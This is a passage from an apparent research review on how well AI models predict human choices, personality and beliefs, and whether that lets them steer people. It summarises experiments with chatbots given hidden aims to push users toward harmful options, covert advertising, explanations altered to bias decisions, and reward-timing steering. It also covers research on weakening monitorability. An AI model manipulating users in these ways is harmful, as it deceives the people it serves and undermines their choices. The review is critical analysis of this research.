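*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, trained further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%.

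They scored it by the probability pᵢ that it gave to each choice a person actually made, averaged over all N choices:

error = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

A perfect predictor would score 0. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists use for particular kinds of experiment scored 0.56. On a typical trial, Centaur therefore gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44), compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The improvement is moderate, and some of the remaining error is probably noise that no model could predict.

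Centaur kept its lead when a familiar task came with a new story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) or a third slot machine. It did worse on logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had kept out of the training data. On items based on the Law School Admission Test, its error was 1.65, equivalent to assigning about 19% probability to the answer a person gave. Standard questions on that test have five options, so if the experiment kept that format, Centaur predicted people's answers no better than random guessing, though Llama did even worse.

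Most of these predictions are of a person's next choice, made by a model that has been given her earlier ones. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, show how much those earlier choices can help. Suppose one slot machine pays out on 80% of tries and another on 20%, and the payout rates swap after 50 rounds. A program that always predicts the player will repeat her last choice will be right in most rounds, missing only when she switches machines. If the same program plays the game by itself, it never switches. When Centaur played such a game by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines.

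The two teams disagree about another game, in which people try the less promising machine more often when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored about as much as people and earned a similar score. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not respond to the number of choices left. On a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur was worse than a simple specialised model both at predicting people and at playing like them.

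In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur did best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when the instructions were deleted, and on two when everything except the sequence of choices was deleted. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat a response or alternate. They also replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, and Centaur still predicted the choices people had really made. This is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems, because the transcript still showed people pressing other keys, so a good predictor would predict that they would keep ignoring the order.

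Centaur did best with the text intact, so it does use the context. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the criticism shifts the burden of proof but doesn't refute the wider programme. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) object that matching people's behaviour is not evidence of thinking as they do. This objection hardly matters for manipulation, since a model of another agent only has to predict what that agent will do. Shortcuts do matter, because they tend to fail when the situation changes. For example, if a tenant has never had a dispute before, a chatbot has no series of earlier choices to extrapolate from.

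### From the average person to one person

Language models predict people most accurately on average. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants. The experiments measured 476 effects, each being the difference that a message or other treatment made to people's average response. The researchers had GPT-4, now an old model, simulate the participants, and the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at r = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4 predicted the effects as well as human forecasters or better, so AI may already predict people's average responses better than other people do.

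An advertiser needs little more than this, because it can send everyone the version that works best on average. But to predict how the tenant will answer an offer, a chatbot has to know how she differs from the average. According to Pew Research Center, which has experimented with AI respondents, research shows that AI estimates stereotype groups, capture Democratic views better than Republican ones and understate how much people disagree. A simulated population can therefore match the real totals while misrepresenting many individuals. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test, predicting a person's answers to some questions from her answers to others.

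Some companies already offer "digital twins", AI stand-ins for individual survey respondents. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested several versions. One, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points, and newer models did not help. The study comes from Verasight, a survey firm with an interest in the answer, but the pattern fits Pew's summary.

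AI systems model a person much better when they have more information about that person. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes a study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an AI agent from each interview. The agents scored 85% at reproducing their subjects' survey answers. According to *The AI interviewer*, they were nearly as reliable as the participants themselves, who changed some of their answers when asked again two weeks later. A heavy chatbot user may well reveal as much over a few months as in a two-hour interview, though less systematically.

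### Personality from chat logs

In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) of ETH Zurich collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people in the United States and Britain, who also took a standard personality test. They then trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three classes on each of five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, based on their conversations.

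Desmarais (2026) reported in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the models were up to 61% accurate. With three equally common classes, random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Interia's *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów*, a Polish report on the study, gives the lowest accuracy as 35%, which is close to chance. Cögendez and colleagues claim only that the models beat random guessing "in multiple cases". One of the better results was for extraversion, where conversations about relationships and personal reflection raised accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline, or to about 48% if the baseline was one in three.

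The models were best at guessing agreeableness and emotional stability and worst at guessing conscientiousness. They improved with longer histories. According to Desmarais, the researchers consider the risk quite small for individuals but major at large scale. That makes sense, since a sender who reaches millions can benefit from guesses only slightly better than chance.

Unlike a program that reads old logs, a chatbot can also ask questions. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) found that a GPT-4 chatbot's estimates had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's personality test scores when it was told to draw out revealing information, but only 0.22 when the conversation was more natural. Squaring these correlations shows that the estimates accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores with probing and about 5% without it. *Can LLMs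 Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested newer models on fixed text, using 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences, and found that GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model had limited ability to infer personality scores.

### Beliefs and feelings

Someone's personality reveals little about what they believe at a given moment. Theory-of-mind tests measure the ability to infer such beliefs. In a typical test, a bag contains popcorn but has a label that says "chocolate". A girl who can't see inside reads the label, and the test-taker has to say what she thinks is in the bag. Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 had solved 75% of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. But Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to such tasks could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail. When he made the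 bag transparent, so that the girl could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she expected chocolate.

Researchers disagree about what passing these tests shows. Psychologists have published the stories in many versions, and language models train on published text, so a model may recognise the plot without tracking anyone's beliefs. Current models probably handle transparent bags, but their developers can also train them on Ullman's variations. A higher score would not settle this unless the situations were really new.

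A more practical test is whether a model can tell how someone felt. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested models on an exchange in which a chatbot mistook a user's decision to postpone something for a decision never to do it. The user was furious. Models recognised this in only 13 of 40 sessions, and usually predicted mild unease. Claude Sonnet identified the chatbot's mistake in four of its five sessions but never recognised the fury, while GPT-5.2 recognised the fury in all four of its sessions. Stronger models tended to do better, but the ranking is uncertain because each model had so few sessions.

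A more capable AI system isn't always a better model of people, though. A good model of a reader should assign low probability to the words that surprise the reader. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read. The models are trained on far more text than any person reads and retain more of it, so they predict words that would surprise a human reader.

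### Expecting too much reasoning from people

Something similar happens in a guessing game that economists use to measure depth of reasoning. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to, say, two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If they all work that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0. Most people stop well before 0. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in 1995, nobody chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10.

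In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of the game, with 50 answers for each, against opponents described as the participants in earlier experiments. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They tended to assume their opponents were more sophisticated than human players assume. This can lose the game against real people. If the average is 30, the target is 20, and someone who picks 25 beats a player who expected perfect logic and picked 0.

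The models also all missed the one case in which 0 can't lose, which is a game with only two players. The lower number is then always closer to two-thirds of the average. Few people notice this either. In an earlier experiment, only 10% of undergraduates chose 0, compared with 37% of the audience at academic conferences on decision-making.

These errors may be temporary. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained to reason before answering did far better at such games than other models and could outperform human subjects. Models also don't always expect too much. Alekseenko and colleagues mention a different game, about requesting money, in which language models reasoned less deeply than people.

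### What the person supplies

A conversation can make a system seem to know more about someone than it does. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made this point in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), after filming people as they tried to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The machine could detect only a few things, such as a button press, and missed the users' talk, hesitations and most of their mistakes. But the users assumed each new instruction on the screen was a response to whatever they had just done, and interpreted it that way.

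People do this with much less information. *Position* (2024), a paper on exaggerated claims about AI, describes research from 1944 in which people saw a human story in the movements of flat shapes, even when the movements were random.

A chatbot has far more information than the photocopier had, but it still receives only what the user types or what a microphone or camera picks up. If it tells the tenant that the dispute over her deposit must be exhausting, she may feel understood, although the sentence would suit almost any tenant. Suchman's argument is therefore a reason to discount people's reports that an AI "gets" them. The system can still do harm, since someone who feels understood may reveal more, which will improve the chatbot's model of her.

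### Where people expect AI to succeed

People seem to be better at predicting other people than at predicting machines. Binz and colleagues gave Centaur a task from an earlier study, in which participants predicted the choices of either humans or an artificial agent in four economic games. Centaur, standing in for a participant, correctly predicted the humans' choices 64% of the time and the agent's 35% of the time. The people in the original study showed the same pattern.

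A chatbot's users constantly have to guess what it will get right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that a model's usefulness depends on these guesses. They write its performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the share of people's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not ordinary single-variable calculus. The second is better on every test. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with an easier one and get a wrong answer, which would not happen with the first.

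To study how people draw such conclusions, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed a pattern. BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted these changes better than larger models did, so language models can partly predict how people will misjudge a model's abilities.

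When mistakes mattered little, people's expectations matched larger models better than smaller ones. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a short exchange made people overconfident about them. These models are old, but the problem may persist as long as AI has strengths and weaknesses that people don't expect together. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already found that people expect an AI agent that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against it.

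People seem to predict how AI will behave by assuming it resembles them. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants projected their own preferences onto AI when predicting its choices. It also cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people assume a language model will struggle with whatever humans find difficult. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people expect the model to be rational and cooperative in such games. The person and the model may therefore each overestimate how logically the other will play.

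*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that GPT-4's explanations did very little to help people predict its answers. Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. They were right more than 80% of the time when the follow-up only adjusted a quantity, but just 40% of the time, even with the explanation, when it reversed an assumption in the original question. The sample is small, but it is worrying that confidence rose so much when accuracy barely improved.

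People can predict some kinds of system much better. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026) argues that a complex algorithm is predictable if it follows a concept that comes readily to mind, forms a single idea and matches what the algorithm does. When an algorithm met all three conditions, 61% of participants worked out largely or completely what it was doing, compared with less than 1% when an algorithm did not. Some participants with a wrong idea of the algorithm still predicted it well. A single idea can hardly cover everything a general-purpose chatbot does, but a company could design a narrower tool with these conditions in mind.

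A user's picture of a chatbot can also go out of date even without a company update. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, note that a chatbot with a memory adapts to each person. By the five-hundredth conversation, it is noticeably different from how it was in the tenth. This also limits what users can learn from each other, because the same app may behave differently for two people.

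### Hidden advertising and flattery

People who can't predict what a chatbot will do may also fail to notice when it is working against them. In 2024 Brian Tang, Kang Shin and colleagues had 179 people use chatbots with no advertising, with labelled advertising, or with unlabelled advertising worked into the answers. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements, and they rated answers with unlabelled advertising more highly. Once they learned about the practice, they found it manipulative and intrusive.

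Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied a wider range of "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that trick or pressure users. They showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily spotted false claims of authority, commercial bias and prying questions, but they often mistook flattery, politeness and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were focused on a task or doubted their own judgement.

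Most participants rejected manipulation when they recognised it, but a few accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants could also compare the two replies, which made manipulation easier to notice than it is for ordinary users, who see only one.

### What developers can do that users cannot

Developers are in a much better position than users to understand a model. They can copy it, run the tenant's conversation a thousand times, change one sentence and count how often the advice changes. Nobody can do that with the tenant. Copying also lets them compare a model before and after an update, or test it with an invented user.

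They can look inside as well. *Interpretability* research tries to work out what a model is doing from its *activations*, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. One of the simplest tools is a linear probe. Given a list of activations a, the probe multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(success) = σ(w · a + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to past examples. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics or programming problem before it has written a word. By sending each problem to the model most likely to solve it, the researchers matched the accuracy of a more expensive approach at 70% less cost.

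The probes also showed that what is difficult for a model differs systematically from what is difficult for people. Users who judge a model by human standards therefore miss something its developers can measure. But a probe tests only for what its designers chose to look for. Its result is easy to check when the question is whether a sum is correct, but finding a motive nobody has thought to look for is much harder. In some cases, progress was also limited by the reliability of the probes themselves.

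Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it, though this is less useful than reading a person's reasoning. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares the two. When people's reasoning failed, their writing became less coherent. The models' writing tended to stay coherent whether or not the answer was right, and on one measure the difference between good and bad reasoning was less than a quarter as large as in people. Fluent reasoning from a model may therefore reassure a reader even when it is wrong.

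In some ways, developers are also becoming less able to tell what their systems are doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. They based this finding on AISI's own tests of leading models. More capable systems could therefore become harder for their makers to predict, even as the tools for inspecting them improve.

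### Who has the better model of whom?

The comparison is hard to quantify for users because none of these studies measures how well the same people and the same system model each other. People predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61% of the time, and Centaur assigned about 64% probability to the choices people made, but the tasks were unrelated. A user knows her own circumstances and can keep them to herself, so in a single conversation a chatbot may not model her better than she models it. The company that runs the chatbot probably does have the better model, because it can compare her with millions of other users.

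Developers, though, probably still model the systems they build better than those systems model them, at least in situations they can reproduce. They can't try every conversation in advance, and they can miss more when an agent works for hours in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers also own the tools that give them this advantage, so the tools don't help the tenant unless developers share the results or let outsiders run tests.

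The AI itself may have less information than either the company or its developers. A chatbot has its training, the current conversation and whatever notes the company gives it. It doesn't learn how the tenant reacted after she closed the app, or which wording persuaded a million other people, unless someone feeds that information back into it. It also judges its own abilities poorly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had Llama, GPT and Claude models estimate their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although the newer Claude models did so less than the older ones. An overconfident system could still predict people well, but it would have more trouble planning around its own abilities and limits.

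## Does modelling people let AI steer them?

To steer someone, a system has to predict how her choices will change when it alters something, such as the rewards she gets, the explanations she sees or the arguments she hears. Researchers have built systems that do this for simple, repeated choices. In conversation, chatbots can now change people's minds better than expert humans can, but they seem to do it mostly without knowing much about the person.

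### Steering people with rewards

The clearest demonstration comes from *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), in which people chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. A smiley face after a choice meant a reward, and a sad face meant none. Before each choice, a hidden program decided which squares would give a reward. The program tried to make people favour one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't simply put more rewards on the target.

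The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate people, using records of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. The network used a player's last choice, the result of that choice and a running summary of the game to estimate how likely the player was to pick each square next. The researchers then froze this network and let a second system practise on it, because the second system needed far more games than volunteers could have played. The second system learned by trial and error where to place the rewards, scoring a point whenever the first network picked the target. Finally, the researchers tested the two systems together on 157 new people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. In this test, the first network only followed each person's choices and updated its summary, which the second system used to place the next rewards.

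These people picked the target 70% of the time, although one might expect 50% from equal rewards. The imitation had picked it 76.4% of the time, so the steering was only slightly less effective on real people.

The system worked by timing the rewards. A player sees the result only for the square she picks, so she never sees a reward on the other square. The system placed the target's rewards in rounds when she would probably pick the target, and used up the other square's rewards in those same rounds. The target therefore seemed to her to give more rewards, although the system never misreported a result.

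This is good evidence that a predictive model can be used to control people's choices, because the timing works only if the system can predict the next choice. But the conditions were very favourable to the system. It controlled every payoff, and the player had nothing else to go on and little reason to care which square she picked. She could have protected herself by tossing a coin, as in matching pennies. Dezfouli and colleagues report that the method also worked in a task that required people to hold back a response and in a game where players exchanged money. They trained one version for the money game to bring about a fair outcome, so the technique can also serve good ends.

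*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 follow-up by George, Iyer and colleagues, looked at what the steering does to the player. It replaced the imitation with a network of just four internal numbers, small enough for the researchers to map its behaviour completely. They looked for the preference a player would settle at if she kept getting no reward. This moved from a 44% chance of picking an option in ordinary play to a 75% chance under steering (−0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale). The steering had therefore changed how players responded to going unrewarded in general, as well as their choices in particular rounds.

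George and colleagues could also partly predict people's susceptibility from how they had played beforehand (a correlation of −0.60). The 36% or so of players who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options. The researchers propose an audit that fits a small network to each user's behaviour and flags any drift outside the normal range. That range would be hard to establish, because a platform that steers everybody may have no unsteered users to compare with, and the company holds the records in any case.

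### Explanations chosen for their effect

A system can also steer people by changing how it explains its advice. In Li and Yin's *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants made decisions with an AI's help. In one task, they saw seven facts about a person, the AI's guess about whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, and an explanation showing how much each fact counted for or against the guess. The other tasks were predicting reoffending and spotting biased or toxic text.

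Li and Yin trained a small network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task to predict what someone would decide, given the case, the AI's advice and the explanation. They then started from a random explanation and adjusted it a little at a time until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The AI's advice stayed the same, and the new explanation still had to add up in favour of that advice. In the income task, they wanted participants to class men as high earners and women as low earners.

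The method worked on new participants, whose decisions became significantly less fair. When Li and Yin used it to help people instead, decisions improved in most tasks. Participants generally noticed nothing odd about the altered explanations.

The network predicted people's decisions correctly only 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task, while guessing between two options would be right about half the time. It also used no information about the individual, since everyone in the altered condition who looked at the same case got the same explanation. A mediocre model of the average person was therefore enough to steer a group. That makes it less reassuring that current systems misread many individuals. A tenant who asks her chatbot to explain its advice isn't necessarily safer either, because someone may have chosen the explanation for its effect on her.

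### A hidden aim is enough

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could steer people's decisions. They had 233 people each discuss imaginary decisions with one of three chatbots. Some decisions were about purchases and others were about emotional problems, such as conflicts with other people. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The first chatbot tried to help, the second secretly aimed to push the user towards a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of aim and also a set of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option after the conversation.

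| Decision | Helpful chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures (35.8% for the helpful chatbot and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim), so the exact size of that effect is uncertain, but it is large either way.

The tactics made no difference to how often people switched, presumably because the language model had already learned how to push a product from sales talk in its training data. They may have made the chatbot's hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the chatbot used the tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden aim. Even so, more than three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative chatbot found it helpful.

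Nobody in this experiment stood to lose anything, and people may be more careful with their own money. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) tested a real but low-stakes choice. Its 2,012 participants used either a search engine or a chatbot to pick an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling participants. The chatbots' promotion nearly tripled how often people chose a sponsored book.

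In both experiments, the chatbot's goal made a large difference. If a landlords' association runs the tenant's chatbot, that probably matters more to her than how much the chatbot has inferred about her.

### How much does knowing the person add?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, directly measured how much having personal information helps AI persuade people. Most of their 76,977 British adult participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after.

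In some conversations, the model had the participant's initial opinion and her reasons for it, and sometimes nine further details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version of it added more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two other instructions did worse than the simple one: *moral reframing*, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and *deep canvassing*, which draws out the listener's experiences. Both depend heavily on understanding the listener, so one would expect them to do well if such understanding were the main source of persuasion.

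Another experiment from the same year is more favourable to personalisation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater about 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it was not clearly better than a human. The much larger study gives a more precise estimate, and it compares AI that has personal information with AI that doesn't, whereas the 64% compares AI with people. The best guess is probably that this kind of information makes AI slightly more persuasive.

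The 0.43 points measure only the effect of giving a chatbot a short file on someone, though, and a chatbot without a file can still respond to what the person writes. In the 2025 study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person, but a conversation also has room for more arguments.

Another test in the same study suggests that predicting reactions does help. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts how far each possible reply will shift the listener's belief, given the conversation so far. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift belief the most. With open models, this method added 2.32 points. It also led the models to make about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, but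 at the study's average of 0.30 points per claim, those would explain only about 0.35 points. Most of the gain seems to have come from something else, perhaps from choosing replies that suited the listener at that point in the conversation. With the leading commercial models of the time, the method added only 0.63 points.

Better sensors might make individual modelling more useful. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people each had four conversations with a chatbot that, in some conversations, secretly adapted to their physiological signals. Before they learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on average with the sensing on and 2.33 with it off. Once they knew, the difference shrank to 0.33 and was no longer statistically significant. This is the kind of feedback loop Rosenberg worries about, but the study is tiny, and people's ratings of a chatbot's persuasiveness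 may not reflect how much it changes their minds.

### Outarguing the debaters

If chatbots persuaded people mainly by understanding them, skilled human persuaders should be hard to beat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and the AI systems were told to persuade by providing information.

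The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

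| Persuader | Shift in listeners' opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader was reliably better than the AI, which was also more persuasive on all ten policy issues in the first two experiments.

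The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2). Its lead had come from how much it could write, and any advantage it had in reading people was too small to show when both sides wrote the same number of words.

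### Many arguments in place of the right one

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words matter because they contain more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far listeners' opinions moved. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and humans no longer differed clearly in persuasiveness. Restricting the AI also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, and their sense that it understood them by about 7.

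The data don't show why more claims would persuade people better. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A third possibility, the most relevant to modelling, is that people differ in which argument persuades them, so a persuader who makes many arguments is more likely to include the right one.

Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being the one that moves a particular listener. The chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is

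1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ,

which is about 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. A persuader who knew the listener perfectly would need only one claim. The 5% is invented, but it shows how quantity could do the work of insight. A chatbot doesn't need to know whether the tenant cares most about cost, stress or fairness if it has time to cover all of them.

On this account, personal information should help a persuader more when they can say less. This could partly explain why Salvi's debates, which had only an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, showed more benefit from it. Personalisation may therefore help more in a short notification or a single line in a shop's chat window than in a long conversation.

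The claim-density account has some weak points. Restricting the AI changed its speed, the length of its replies and its number of claims at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied conversations more selectively while a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The chatbot was much less effective when it couldn't use facts, but cutting its replies to about half their length, with a third fewer claims, made no detectable difference. This looks like a problem for the account, though perhaps only a small one. In the UK study, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. On that pattern, cutting claims by a third would reduce persuasion by only about 1.5 points, which is less than the uncertainty of about 4 points either way in the *Just the Facts* comparisons.

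The account may also apply only to opinions. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give Save the Children 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional canvassers did. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which conversations packed with information did less to get people to take political action. Accepting half a deposit is an action, so whatever changes the tenant's opinion of her case may not get her to sign.

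### Persuasion or manipulation?

A listener could in principle check and reject each of 37 factual claims from a chatbot, so the chatbot seems to be persuading, but few people can check that many in a conversation of about 14 minutes. In the 2026 experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false (a correlation of 0.05). In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A system that chooses the reply that will shift belief most is careless in Klenk's sense, because nothing in its training rewards it for showing people good reasons.

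In 2024, the psychologist Thomas Costello and his co-authors reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Their 2026 paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reports the opposite effect. The same ability can therefore lead people toward true or false beliefs, depending on the model's instructions.

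It isn't clear how much a warning helps. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it was trying to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, telling people this made no detectable difference. The British experiment used political issues on which chatbots had been especially persuasive, while *Just the Facts* dealt with conspiracy theories, where strong evidence against the belief usually exists. A warning may make advocacy less persuasive without weakening evidence as much, which would be a good result.

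### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of it remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

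An average shift of 1.9 points is still surprising so long after a single short chat, and it suggests that participants weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But it is too small to count as control over what people think. Fading also matters less if the decision is immediate, because the persuasion only has to last until the tenant signs or the advertiser's customer pays.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

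In all these studies, people took part in an arranged conversation with a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use, randomly assigning 3,160 people to groups that used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

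Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an argument about politics.

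This is the strongest evidence so far against the fear that chatbots will quietly change people's politics. It is also credible because Kalla had earlier reported how persuasive chatbots can be. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

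The result depends on the subject, however. Most people rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy, so a chatbot that waits for the topic to come up will have few chances to argue. The tenant, by contrast, brings up her deposit herself and keeps returning to it until the dispute is over. A chatbot trying to get her to settle would have as many chances as it needed. People in the book experiment had also come to the chatbot with the subject in mind, to choose a book, and the hidden promotion had a large effect.

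### Where is the persuasion outside the laboratory?

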